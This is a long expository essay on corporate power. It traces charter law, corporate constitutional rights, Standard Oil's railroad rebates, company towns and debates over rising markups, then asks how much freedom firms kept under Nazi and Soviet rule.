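Charles I granted a similar charter in 1628 to the Massachusetts Bay Company, whose governor, assistants and general court became the government of a colony. A second charter in 1691 kept the same outline, and its main provisions passed into the Massachusetts constitution of 1780, which is still in force.

After independence, the American states gave business corporations much less power. Legislatures typically chartered each company by a separate act, which allowed the company to build one bridge or run one bank and often limited its capital, its lifetime or the tolls it could charge. Judges read these charters narrowly. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the owners of a toll bridge in Boston objected that Massachusetts had chartered a competing bridge nearby. The Supreme Court ruled against them because their charter did not expressly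 promise a monopoly.

Under the rule against acting *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), a corporation could do only what its charter authorised. The Central Transportation Company, which owned railway sleeping cars, leased its entire business to the Pullman company for 99 years. When it sued Pullman for unpaid rent, the Supreme Court held in 1891 that the lease was void because the company had never had the power to make it. The rule narrowed a corporation's options and made its contracts less reliable, since either side might escape a bad bargain by pointing to the charter.

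General incorporation laws removed the need to petition a legislature. An early New York law, passed in 1811, let certain manufacturers form a corporation by filing a document, but limited its capital to $100,000 and its life to 20 years. Other states followed during the century, and legislatures gradually dropped the limits on size, duration and purpose. Modern statutes generally allow any lawful business, so the *ultra vires* rule now forbids little.

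The law was slower to let corporations own shares in other corporations, which normally required specific permission. To get around this restriction, the shareholders of some forty oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees in 1882, who ran the companies together as the Standard Oil Trust. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 1892 that Standard Oil of Ohio had exceeded its powers by taking part. By then such arrangements were unnecessary, because New Jersey had passed a law in 1889 giving corporations general permission to hold shares in other corporations. The state collected fees from the companies that came to register there.

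Holding companies let an investor control a business with a small share of its capital. An investor who owns just over half of a holding company, which owns just over half of a manufacturer, controls the manufacturer with little more than a quarter of its capital. Adding another holding company on top reduces the necessary share to about an eighth. The same method can bring competitors under one management, which increases the investor's power over rivals and customers as well as over other shareholders. But New Jersey's permission did not override federal law. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company that controlled two competing railways.

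### Constitutional rights

Unlike the features of the corporate form, constitutional rights mainly add to a corporation's security, because an ordinary law cannot remove them.

New Hampshire rewrote Dartmouth College's charter to bring the college under state control. In 1819 the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbade the state to impair. But one justice noted that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when granting it, and states began to do so routinely.

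In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute, the chief justice announced before oral argument that the Court considered corporations to be covered by the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person equal protection of the laws. The Court decided the case on another ground and never explained the announcement, but later decisions treated the matter as settled. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court protected corporations from unreasonable searches but refused them the right not to incriminate themselves. It reasoned that the state creates corporations and may investigate whether they have abused their powers.

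The most disputed cases concerned the right to political speech. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted corporate spending on referendum campaigns. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Court let a state restrict corporate spending on candidates, partly because legal advantages such as limited liability and perpetual life help corporations accumulate wealth. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) overruled *Austin* by five votes to four. The majority held that the government could not require corporations to give up free speech in exchange for those advantages. Corporations may therefore spend without limit on election messages produced independently of candidates, although federal law still bars them from contributing directly to a candidate's campaign.

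### Public grant or private contract?

*Austin* and *Citizens United* rest on different answers to the old question of whether the state may attach any conditions it likes to something it created.

Ciepley (2013), in *Beyond Public and Private*, argues that corporate power is granted by government, which gives a corporation its legal personality and its authority over the people inside it, while private individuals organise and finance it. Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments" and wants the law to treat them as a separate category, neither public nor private. He argues that it is a mistake to see them as contractual associations of property owners, because this gives them rights they should not have and makes them less responsible.

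Jensen and Meckling (1976) take the opposing view in *Theory of the Firm*, describing the firm as a legal fiction that connects contracts between individuals. Easterbrook and Fischel (1989), in *The Corporate Contract*, treat corporate law as a set of standard terms that investors and managers would mostly have chosen anyway, saving them the cost of writing their own. If this view is right, a restriction on a corporation is a restriction on the people who made these agreements, and needs the same justification as any other limit on their freedom.

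The contract view explains management by a committee, promises not to withdraw, and limited liability towards lenders, since people arranged all three without special law. It explains entity shielding and limited liability towards accident victims less well, because both take rights away from people who never agreed to them. Ciepley's argument is stronger on these two features.

A defender of the contract view can reply that a landowner's rights also bind every passer-by without their agreement, yet we do not conclude that the state may impose any condition it likes on owning a house. The reply is right that legal creation alone does not give the state unlimited authority over what it has created. The state issues driving licences, for example, but it could not reasonably require drivers to stop criticising the governor. General incorporation also makes the corporate form look less like a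 special favour, since nearly anyone can now incorporate for a small fee.

But a condition may be justified when it addresses a burden the privilege places on others. If limited liability leaves the poisoned town with part of the cost of the leak, the state can require the company to carry insurance or let the victims claim against the shareholders. Neither measure takes away anything the shareholders could have secured by contract. A ban on political spending needs a further argument, such as that wealth accumulated with the help of the corporate form distorts elections. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in *Austin* and rejected it in *Citizens United*, and the origin of the corporation's powers does not settle which decision was right.

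The two views therefore differ less in practice than they seem to. Even if a corporation is only a set of contracts, the state may regulate it, as it regulates contracts when it sets minimum wages or forbids price-fixing. The grant view adds a reason to reconsider the privileges themselves, without first showing that a particular company has done something wrong.

Neither view settles who should be able to withdraw those privileges, or how. A legislature that changes the terms for all corporations narrows what each can do. But if an official can cancel any single company's charter at will, every other company has a reason to please that official.

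## Does light regulation make corporations more powerful?

In the 1870s, the United States was close to a lightly regulated market. Congress did not pass its first general antitrust law, the Sherman Act, until 1890, and by then one company refined most of the country's oil.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had about 10% of the refining market at the start of 1871 and a third by 1873, according to Epstein, a writer who defends the company's record. FEE, a free-market education group, puts the company's peak share at 90% in 1899. The company's opponents used similar figures. Frank B. Kellogg, the government's lawyer, told the Supreme Court that one holding company controlled 114 corporations and between 85 and 97% of the business (*Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*).

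Much of Standard Oil's advantage came from paying less for freight. Refiners in Cleveland shipped much of their oil east by rail, and from 1868 the railroads gave Standard Oil rebates. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, describes the South Improvement scheme of 1871–72, which would have gone much further. On a nominal freight rate of $2.00 a barrel, one large refiner in each refining centre would get back 50 cents on each barrel of its own oil and another 50 cents on every barrel that an independent refiner shipped. If Standard Oil and its rivals each sent 100 barrels, the rivals would pay $200 and Standard Oil would pay $100 after both payments. In exchange, the favoured refiners would divide their shipments among the railroads in agreed proportions, so that no railroad gained by undercutting the others.

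The scheme collapsed before it took effect, but Crane thinks rumours of it were enough to frighten nearby refiners, most of whom sold out to Standard Oil. In its 1911 opinion, the Supreme Court repeats a figure of all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries, while Epstein counts 21 of 26. Standard Oil's lawyers objected that some of these sales came before anyone signed the South Improvement contract in January 1872. Crane answers that the parties had settled its terms by late 1871.

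The law left room for discriminatory railroad rebates. A railroad generally broke the common law by giving one shipper such a rebate, but the shipper did not break it by accepting, and federal law generally did not make shippers liable until 1903.

Nobody has shown that Standard Oil's rebates were in proportion to the money it saved the railroads, though its defenders say that it earned them. It promised one railroad, the Lake Shore, sixty carloads a day, enough to run trains made up entirely of oil cars. The railroad's executives said this would cut the round trip to New York from thirty days to ten, and the money tied up in cars from $900,000 to $300,000. Crane accepts that there were real savings, but Standard Oil's own lawyers did not pursue the argument that the rebates were in proportion to them. The company also worked to stop the railroads from offering independent refiners the same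 discounts, which it would not have needed to do if it had received the rebates only because it was more efficient.

McGee (1958) reexamined the Standard Oil case and concluded that the company had not systematically sold below cost to drive out its rivals. That charge is more popular, but it has held up less well since McGee's review.

Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard Oil became dominant because it helped the railroads keep freight rates high. It policed the railroads' agreement by moving its shipments from one line to another, and in return the railroads charged other refiners more. Granitz and Klein argue that Standard Oil had no independent market power in refining, because its power over prices vanished whenever the railroads' agreement broke down. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining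 Monopoly*, calls this the dominant theory, although he seeks to revise it.

If Granitz and Klein are right, Standard Oil needed a bottleneck as well as an absence of regulation to become powerful. The bottleneck was the small number of railroads that could carry oil to the coast. If twenty lines had competed, the company could have asked for the same contracts, but no railroad could have made Standard Oil's rivals pay double. The company's share of refining later fell to roughly two-thirds, as competitors opened new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. That decline was well under way when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to break up the company in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911).

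### Company towns

Standard Oil's power was mostly over rivals and customers. An employer could have much more power over its workers if it also owned the place where they lived.

The Pullman sleeping-car company began building a town for its workers south of Chicago in 1880 and owned the houses. When orders fell in 1893, it cut wages by about a quarter but left rents unchanged. The workers struck in 1894 and lost. Four years later the Illinois Supreme Court ordered Pullman to give up the town because its charter did not authorise it to run one.

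Coal companies in the Appalachian mountains often had more control over their workers because many mines were far from any other settlement. The company owned the houses and the store, and it might pay part of the wages in scrip, private tokens that only the company store accepted at face value. A miner who joined a strike could lose his house along with his job. From 1866, mine owners in Pennsylvania could also have their own police, buying each officer's commission from the state for a dollar.

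Apart from the police, most of this followed from ordinary property and contract law, which lets a company that owns every building in a valley decide who lives and trades there.

Even so, mine owners had to attract workers. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found that company stores generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby. Miners moved often, and a mine with an expensive store had to offer higher wages to get them. This is good evidence that not every company town trapped its workers. It applies less well to a miner with no savings during a strike, who could not easily move his family to look for work elsewhere.

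### Firms that must take the market price

Now suppose twenty companies sell identical fertiliser for $300 a tonne, and customers can easily switch between them. A company that charges $310 sells nothing, and one that charges $290 loses $10 on every tonne it could have sold for $300. The law lets the directors set any price, but only $300 makes commercial sense. If they also want to treat the company's waste more thoroughly than the law requires, they have to pay for it from a price that barely covers costs.

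Economists measure how far a firm has escaped from this position by its markup, the ratio of its price to its marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. Let ε be the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. If ε is greater than 1, a profit-maximising firm sets its markup at

μ = ε / (ε − 1)

When customers leave readily and ε is 51, the markup is 1.02, so the price is 2% above marginal cost. When they have few alternatives and ε is 3, the markup is 1.5, so the price is 50% above marginal cost. The firm can spend some of that margin on things it doesn't need to survive, although part may have to cover fixed costs such as research or a head office.

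*Rational Choice and Social Theory* (Satz and Ferejohn, 1994) argues from cases like the twenty fertiliser companies that where rational choice theory succeeds best, the explanation for agents' behaviour lies in their environment rather than their psychology. The theory predicts behaviour by assuming that agents choose the best means to their goals, and most philosophers read it as a theory of psychology, in which beliefs and desires cause the choice. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, sets out why this reading fits those successes badly. Economists can predict that a firm will maximise profit without knowing whether its managers are greedy, love the product or copy whatever worked last year. Replacing the managers would not change the firm's behaviour, because a firm that behaved differently would fail. The environment therefore selects for managers whose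 psychology suits it. Satz and Ferejohn do not deny that managers have beliefs and desires, but they hold that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

This complicates the case for group agents, which relies partly on economists' success in treating firms as profit-seeking agents. If Satz and Ferejohn are right, that approach works best where firms have the least choice. A company that must maximise profit or close may still be an agent, but its goal reflects its market more than its board. It has little self-direction, even though no official has given it an order.

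Open for Debate's *Corporations* (2023), a post on a Cardiff University blog, objects that this kind of theory overlooks how much freedom the people who run companies have. It gives the example of Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned 0.02% of the oil company Exxon and persuaded other shareholders to elect its environmentally minded nominees to the board, against Exxon's wishes. It also cites Elon Musk, who has pursued political aims through X, formerly Twitter, and lost revenue as a result. Both examples are persuasive about large companies with big reserves or a rich owner, but they don't show that one of twenty fertiliser companies could do the same. They also fit the view that a firm can choose its goals only when it has money to spare. Market selection takes time, and a firm with enough cash can ignore it for years.

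### Have American firms gained market power?

The number of firms with money to spare depends on how strong competition is, and economists disagree sharply about whether competition has weakened in the United States. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, estimating markups for publicly traded American firms from 1955 to 2016.

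A firm's accounts do not show its marginal cost, so it has to be inferred. If a firm keeps its costs as low as it can, then

μ = θ × (sales / cost of goods sold)

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of its variable inputs, such as materials and production labour. A firm with sales of $150 million, a cost of goods sold of $100 million and a θ of 0.85 has an estimated markup of 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275. Sales and costs come from published accounts, and De Loecker and colleagues estimated θ statistically for each sector and period.

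"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" found that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup did not change. The increase came from firms that already had high markups, which raised them further and took a larger share of sales. Overhead also grew, from 15% to 21% of total costs, but not enough to offset the higher markups, and the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales to 8%.

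Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, tried to reproduce these results and found that the code dropped 27% of the observations for reasons the article did not mention. Most of the missing observations came from firms that had not reported overhead separately. Accounting rules do not require firms to do this, and companies such as Ford, Delta and Citigroup have not done it consistently.

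With these observations restored, the average markup still reaches a similar level by 2016, but almost all of the rise comes from finance and insurance. Much of this is an accounting effect, because the data include a bank's interest income in sales but usually omit its interest payments from cost of goods sold. This gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae an estimated markup of 2,130%. Outside finance and insurance, the average rises only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

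De Loecker and colleagues replied in 2025 that a few small pharmaceutical firms with very low sales had distorted the new figures. Benkard and colleagues then excluded the whole pharmaceutical industry, and the results barely changed. That seems a good answer to this objection, but De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain in a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that markups have risen.

A more basic criticism, made in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond and colleagues, 2021), is that θ is estimated from revenue, because accounts don't record physical output. A firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so its revenue rises more slowly than its output, and the estimate gives θ/μ instead of θ. Multiplying this by sales divided by cost of goods sold, which equals μ/θ by the formula above, gives an estimated markup of 1, whatever the true markup is. *The hitchhiker's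 guide to markup estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2026) argues that financial data can still give good estimates of trends in markups and of differences between firms, even if the level is unreliable.

Two of the original findings still hold in the full data, excluding finance. Sales have moved towards firms with high markups, and the highest markups have risen, though by about half as much as De Loecker and colleagues reported. But average markups within existing firms have fallen, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of competition.

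None of this shows that lighter regulation caused markups to rise. De Loecker and colleagues take no position in the article on the cause, but mention new technology and weaker antitrust enforcement as possible explanations. In *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, Miller (2024) reviewed long-run studies of particular industries and found that they pointed to technology rather than weak enforcement. Baker and Scott Morton dispute his interpretation and hold that market power has been growing for decades.

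Firms can also have power over wages. The working paper *Markup or Markdown* finds that price markups have been stable once we account for this power. It also finds that the wage markdown, the gap between what workers add to revenue and what they earn, has nearly doubled. The direct evidence on how law affects power over wages comes from cases where a government changed one employment rule.

### Two changes in employment law

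Until 1875, British Master and Servant law made it a crime for a worker to break an employment contract, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil claim. In the last years of the law, employers in England and Wales brought roughly 10,000 prosecutions a year.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, studied when employers prosecuted workers for breaking their contracts, and what happened after employers lost this power. When the price of textiles, iron or coal rose, labour became scarcer in the places that produced them, which gave workers more reason to leave for another employer. Prosecutions in those places also rose. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where employers had prosecuted more workers. Employers seem to have used the threat of prison to avoid paying the market wage.

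The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced the published results and then varied the method in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (2024). The results held in half of the checks, and the test statistics, which compare an estimate with its margin of error, averaged 74% of their original size. The link between prices and prosecutions was particularly sensitive to comparing these prosecutions with those for other offences and to allowing for each region's own changes from year to year.

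Modern employers can ask workers to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join or start a competing firm. ProMarket's *Banning Noncompete Agreements Benefits Low-Wage Workers* mentions sandwich makers and camp counsellors on the minimum wage who had signed one. In 2008 Oregon banned these agreements for workers paid by the hour. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *How Noncompete Agreements Stifle Workers* reports that hourly workers make up 67% of the state's workforce.

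*Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Non-Compete Agreements* (Lipsitz and Starr, 2020) compares the change in hourly workers' pay after the ban on non-competes with the change for workers the ban did not cover. Hourly wages rose by 2–3% on average, and by about 6% after five years. Workers also changed jobs more often and moved into better occupations, and their hours did not fall. Since only about one hourly worker in seven had signed a non-compete, Lipsitz and Starr calculate that the effect on those workers could be as large as 14–21%. They think the true figure is probably lower, because employers may also have had to raise the pay of workers who had not signed one once their colleagues were free to leave.

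Both reforms made it easier for workers to leave, but Oregon added a regulation and Parliament removed one. Oregon restricted what firms may put in a contract. Parliament repealed a criminal law that had given employers a power they could not have created by contract. The number of regulations would therefore be a poor predictor of employers' power. The Oregon ban also took power from some firms while giving others more options, since a restaurant could now hire a cook whose contract with a competitor would previously have prevented it.

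### What light regulation adds

Light regulation gives a corporation more options in almost any market, because it prohibits less. The exception is a company shut out by other firms' contracts. For example, the independent refiners in Cleveland could legally ship as much oil as they liked, but not at a price that kept them in business.

Light regulation increases self-direction much less often. A state that gives few orders lets companies choose their own goals, but strong competition removes most of that choice. The companies that gain self-direction are those with a comfortable margin, which may come from a bottleneck, better technology or an owner who can afford losses.

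A company's power over the people it deals with depends on whether they can leave. A lightly regulated company has little power when people can choose among many employers and suppliers and switch easily. But ordinary property and contract law can give a company a great deal of power when it owns the only railroad, is the only employer in the valley, or can enforce workers' promises not to work for anyone else.

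The effect on security is harder to judge. Enforceable property rights and contracts protect a company against officials and thieves, and having few rules gives officials fewer pretexts to interfere. But a company that grows large under few rules cannot be sure how courts will later judge its conduct. The Sherman Act prohibited restraints of trade in very general terms. In the same decision that broke up Standard Oil, the Supreme Court explained that the Act meant unreasonable restraints. Standard Oil was, however, able to argue its case in open court.

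## How much could firms decide for themselves under totalitarian rule?

The German aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers lost his company in 1933 without a court hearing. Hitler's government wanted his factories for the air force it was secretly building, and he did not want to give up control of them. Officials threatened him with a charge of treason until he signed over his patents and a majority of his shares. The company kept his name and grew enormously by making bombers.

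Most other large German companies stayed in private hands until 1945, unless their owners were Jewish. Historians still disagree about how much those companies could decide for themselves. Soviet enterprises had no private owners, yet their managers spent much of their time bargaining with the state.

### Contracts that a firm could refuse

*The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) argues that private property under the Nazis was more than a formality. The state rationed materials and required licences, but the paper finds that firms still had "ample scope to devise their own production and investment profiles".

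Much of their evidence concerns how the state obtained the plants it wanted for war. It needed synthetic petrol, rubber and fibres so that Germany could fight without imports, but many of these plants would probably lose money once normal trade resumed. Officials usually offered firms a choice of contracts instead of ordering them to build the plants. The state might guarantee a price that covered costs and a fixed profit, pay part of the building costs, or build the plant itself and lease it to the firm.

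The contracts divided the risk differently. Suppose an explosives plant costs 100 million marks and will be worth only 20 million when rearmament ends. A firm that builds it with its own money has to earn 80 million marks above its running costs before then to break even. If the state pays half the building costs, the firm has to earn 30 million. Under a lease, the firm risks almost nothing but does not own the plant afterwards. A firm would therefore prefer to lease a plant with no peacetime use and to own one whose products it expected to keep selling. Firms would have had no reason to make such calculations if they had only been obeying orders.

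Some firms in Nazi Germany refused to make investments the state wanted. De Wendel, a mining company, declined in 1937 to build a plant for making petrol from coal. IG Farben, the country's largest chemical company, declined in 1939 to make more rayon for tyres. The machine maker Froriep would expand only if it received a cheap loan and a tax concession. When officials refused the concession, Froriep refused to invest, and the state gave way. Buchheim and Scherner argue that the regime held back from forcing firms partly because it believed private owners had stronger reasons to be efficient.

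### The threat behind the offers

Hayes (2009), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, agrees that the regime preferred offers to orders. But he thinks firms considered these offers knowing what had happened to others that resisted. His main example is the Ruhr steel companies.

By 1936 rearmament had made steel scarce. Hermann Göring, who ran the Four Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, wanted the Ruhr firms to use iron ore from Salzgitter in northern Germany. The ore contained so much silica that smelting it was not worth the cost at world prices, and much of the industry did not want to use it. In 1937 Göring had the firms' conversations tapped and warned their leaders that he could prosecute them for economic sabotage, and their resistance collapsed. He took the ore fields in return for compensation and founded a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to process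 the ore.

Open coercion of this kind became rarer after 1938, and Buchheim and Scherner count this in favour of their view. Hayes thinks it became rarer because it had worked. In 1934 the government had needed a decree to make firms finance Brabag, a company that made petrol from brown coal. In 1937 it needed only to threaten the steel executives. In 1941 it wanted capital for Kontinentale Öl, a company that would exploit the oil of conquered Eastern Europe, and the firms paid without resisting, partly because they wanted a share of the business.

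We would expect confiscations to fall whether the regime respected firms' choices or had frightened them into compliance, so what executives believed at the time is better evidence. Notes survive from a meeting of leading industrialists in October 1938, shortly after Göring had demanded that industry raise its export earnings by a billion marks within a year. He had threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize whole sectors if industry failed. The writer of the notes, who seems to have been the steel executive Ernst Poensgen, thought the state would expropriate the firms if they gave it cause to call their performance unsatisfactory. In 1939 the regime did appoint a commissioner for coal, with authority over how much the mines produced and who received the coal.

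In a reply printed with Hayes's lecture in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45* (2009), Buchheim and Scherner argued that firms mostly did not take Göring's threats seriously, and that the regime founded the Reichswerke only as a last resort. They noted that in 1936 it was returning the big banks and the largest steel company to private owners. They also argued that if firms accepted state projects for fear of falling behind their competitors, they were acting as firms do in any market. Democracies compel firms too, they added, as West Germany did in 1952 when it made businesses contribute to an investment fund for coal, steel and power.

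The West German comparison is weak because parliament imposed that levy by a published law, and companies could challenge it in the Constitutional Court, which upheld it in 1954. The Ruhr firms had nowhere to challenge Göring. The point about competition is better, and Hayes agrees that executives usually worried less about nationalisation than about losing business to a more cooperative rival. But under the Nazis, the rival might exist only because a firm had refused to cooperate. When IG Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, five new regional firms were set up to compete with it, largely with public money. In 1940 its executives argued for joining a plan to make aluminium in Norway because the Reichswerke might otherwise do so.

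### Projects that the state stopped

The freedom to refuse a contract means little to a company that has no alternative. Hayes criticizes Buchheim and Scherner for looking only at projects the state wanted and leaving out those that companies wanted but the state blocked.

In 1939, the main expansion plans of Degussa, a chemicals and metals company, were a plant for metallic sodium, one of its traditional products, another for hydrogen peroxide, and a large central works to replace its scattered old factories. Johannes Eckell, the official responsible for the chemical industry, refused building permits and materials for the first two plants. He relented in 1942, too late for Degussa to finish either before the war ended. The company concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben, where Eckell used to work. The regime let Degussa spend its own savings on the central works but otherwise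 withheld support, because the project was not vital to the war. Degussa finished only the part that made formaldehyde, after changing the plans to suit the military.

This is probably the strongest evidence on Hayes's side, since the state overruled Degussa's commercial judgement in peacetime and about its own core business. German firms also had limited freedom to use the large reserves they built up in the 1930s, because the state capped dividends and controlled the building materials, machinery and labour that the money would have bought. In some trades the controls were extremely detailed. For example, rules specified to the gram how firms could use gold and silver.

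Buchheim and Scherner answer that the state never controlled everything a firm needed. Firms hoarded materials, chose between customers and paid for investments out of their high profits. That may well be true of many smaller companies, and Hayes mainly criticizes what Buchheim and Scherner say about big business.

State influence also reached inside companies. In 1938 and 1939 the chairmen of IG Farben and Degussa tried to cut spending on new plants, which was about to exhaust the companies' reserves, but failed because several of their division heads preferred to expand with government support. Degussa could not control the debts of the Auergesellschaft, a subsidiary it owned outright, because the Defence Ministry backed the subsidiary's managers. Hayes calls firms in this position "quasi-public". It might be more exact to say they were ceasing to act as single agents, since some of their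 divisions pursued goals their chairmen opposed.

The two sides partly disagree about what "compulsion" means. For Buchheim, it means violence or a clear threat of it. Hayes asks whether a firm would have done the same thing if the state had left it alone. By his standard, IG Farben developed synthetic rubber willingly, because it expected long-term profits, but did not freely choose how fast to expand or where to build. Banken (2020), in *The room for manoeuvre for firms in the Third Reich*, reports a broad consensus that the regime steered firms mainly by changing the conditions they worked under, and steered them best when it paid well and left them some choice. How much choice they had is still contested, but there is less doubt that it shrank. Hayes describes the rationing system as almost airtight from 1942, and Schanetzky, in *Big Steel and World War II*, finds that firms' room for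 decision narrowed especially during the war and in occupied Europe.

### Power over workers and rivals

Companies gained power over their workers even as they lost control over what they produced. The regime destroyed the trade unions in May 1933. Under a law of January 1934, the employer was the "leader" of the plant and the workers were his "followers", who owed him loyalty. State officials regulated wages, so employers could not set them freely, but workers could no longer strike or bargain collectively.

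Employers gained far more power over the people the regime brought to Germany during the war. By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working there, most of them as forced laborers. Firms also hired prisoners from concentration camps. IG Farben built a synthetic rubber plant beside the camp at Auschwitz. Its managers could send prisoners who were too weak to work back to the camp, and the SS murdered many of them. More than 20,000 of the prisoners who worked at the site died.

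Firms paid 3 to 8 marks per camp prisoner for a shift of 11 or 12 hours, according to Hayes (2005). The money went to the SS and other state bodies, not to the workers. Hunger and abuse kept the workers' output low, and the firms responded with more abuse. A company could thus have almost unlimited power over its workers but gain little from it, and it kept that power only as long as the SS supplied prisoners.

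Companies also gained power over some rivals. Thousands of Jewish owners lost their businesses, so the regime's respect for private property depended on who the owner was. The industrialist Friedrich Flick's group used every opportunity to take over Jewish firms. Gutehoffnungshütte, an engineering and steel company whose head, Paul Reusch, was later forced out by the regime, took over only a few and paid fair prices. Banken suggests that such differences may be explained by the choice firms still had. That choice also makes them responsible for what they did. Hayes does not excuse them because of the regime's threats. The Jewish Book Council's review of his later book, *Profits and Persecution* (2025), lists among its main conclusions that big business never raised any material objection to Hitler's aims.

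### Bargaining without an owner

Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, classifies economies by who owns property and whether the state plans production. The Soviet state owned enterprises and planned production centrally. It also appointed managers, set enterprises' tasks and fixed prices, as *Economic optimization and technical efficiency in Russian enterprises* describes.

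Each enterprise received a yearly plan, and its manager earned a bonus for fulfilling it. The encyclopedia article *Ratchet Effect* puts the bonus at 40 to 60% of the manager's monthly salary. But the planners had to rely largely on managers to tell them how much each factory could produce. A manager whose factory could make 110 tractors had a reason to report a capacity of 95, ask for more steel than the factory needed, and keep the surplus for a bad month.

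Managers could also meet their targets by raising prices. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) uses Soviet archives to show that most of the important targets were in rubles. Officially the planners set the prices, and a manager could not simply charge more for the same product. But when an enterprise introduced a new or improved model, the planners based the model's price on the costs that the enterprise itself reported.

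Suppose a factory's plan requires it to produce a million rubles' worth of pumps, and each pump is priced at 1,000 rubles, so it has to make 1,000 pumps. If the manager alters the design slightly and persuades the planners to price the new model at 1,250 rubles, the factory can fulfill its plan with 800 pumps, a fifth fewer.

This happened on a large scale. Officially, Soviet machinery output grew by 11.2% a year between 1951 and 1987. The CIA, which tried to remove the hidden price increases, estimated 5.6%. For fuels, which are much harder to redesign, the official figure was 5.6% and the CIA's was 5.5%.

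Enterprises also used their position against one another. The plan set in broad terms how much suppliers had to deliver, and suppliers then negotiated contracts with particular customers. Harrison and Kim describe suppliers in the defence industry who exaggerated their costs, demanded illegal advance payments, or delayed signing until well into the year. Customers had their own plans to fulfil, so they often had to pay more than the official price. Suppliers therefore had considerable power over their customers, even though they had no private owner and could not choose their line of business.

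### Why a good year could be bad for the manager

If an enterprise exceeded its target, planners usually raised the target the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses the trade-off it creates for the enterprise, in which earning a bonus now means harder targets later.

In a simple version, a manager earns a bonus b for every tonne above the target, and the planners raise the next target by a share λ of the excess. An extra tonne this year earns the manager b. But next year's target is λ tonnes higher, which costs bλ in lost bonus. The loss then shrinks by the share λ each year, because a smaller excess gives the planners less to add. If the manager discounts future income at the rate r, all the later losses together are worth bλ/(r + λ) today. The extra tonne is therefore worth

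b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10% and a λ of 40%, this comes to 0.1/0.5, or a fifth of b. The planners think they are offering 100 rubles for another tonne, but the offer is worth only 20 to the manager. A manager who expects to change jobs soon has less reason to worry about future targets and may produce more.

Keren, Miller and Thornton found in *The Ratchet* that, under the standard Soviet bonus rules, the ratchet would typically but not always lead managers to produce less than they could. Economists have also disputed whether planners really applied the ratchet. David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics proved they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* argues in reply that the same Soviet sources show a ratchet, and that East German planners even changed targets retroactively, partly in response to enterprises' performance.

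Planners might have avoided the problem by promising not to change targets, but managers would have had little reason to believe them. Roland and Sekkat's *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* attributes this to the state being the managers' only employer. A manager whom the ministry treated badly could not work for someone else. In the paper's model, a sizeable private sector makes the state's promises more credible because managers can leave.

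### Who paid for the losses?

An ordinary company that keeps losing money goes bankrupt once it can no longer borrow. A Soviet enterprise that lost money could expect the state to cover the loss with a subsidy, a loan, lower taxes or a higher official price. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

A soft budget constraint makes managers less sensitive to cost. If a machine costs 5 million rubles and saves only 3 million, a private owner loses 2 million by buying it. A Soviet manager who wanted it as a reserve could ask for it anyway, since the ministry would probably make up the difference. When nearly every enterprise asks for more than it needs, materials run short, which gives managers another reason to hoard. Suppliers can then find a buyer for almost anything, which explains much of their power over customers.

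Soviet managers worked hard to extract extra money from their customers, even though the state covered losses. Harrison and Kim explain that planned money came with a planned use, whereas managers could spend unplanned money as they chose. Some pocketed it, but surprisingly often they used it to help the enterprise meet its targets. Harrison and Kim call managers who broke the planners' rules for this purpose "corrupt yet loyal".

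### The reform of 1965

In 1965 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, introduced a reform meant to give enterprises more freedom. It reduced the number of compulsory targets, judged enterprises more by their sales and profits, and let them keep part of their profits for bonuses, housing and investment.

*Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text from the time, points out that the authorities moved the most efficient enterprises to the new system first. These would have outperformed the rest without any reform, so their better results in early comparisons did not show that the new rules had helped. The text also rejects the share of plans fulfilled as a measure of success, because an enterprise with a demanding plan may narrowly miss it and still contribute more than one that easily beats a low target.

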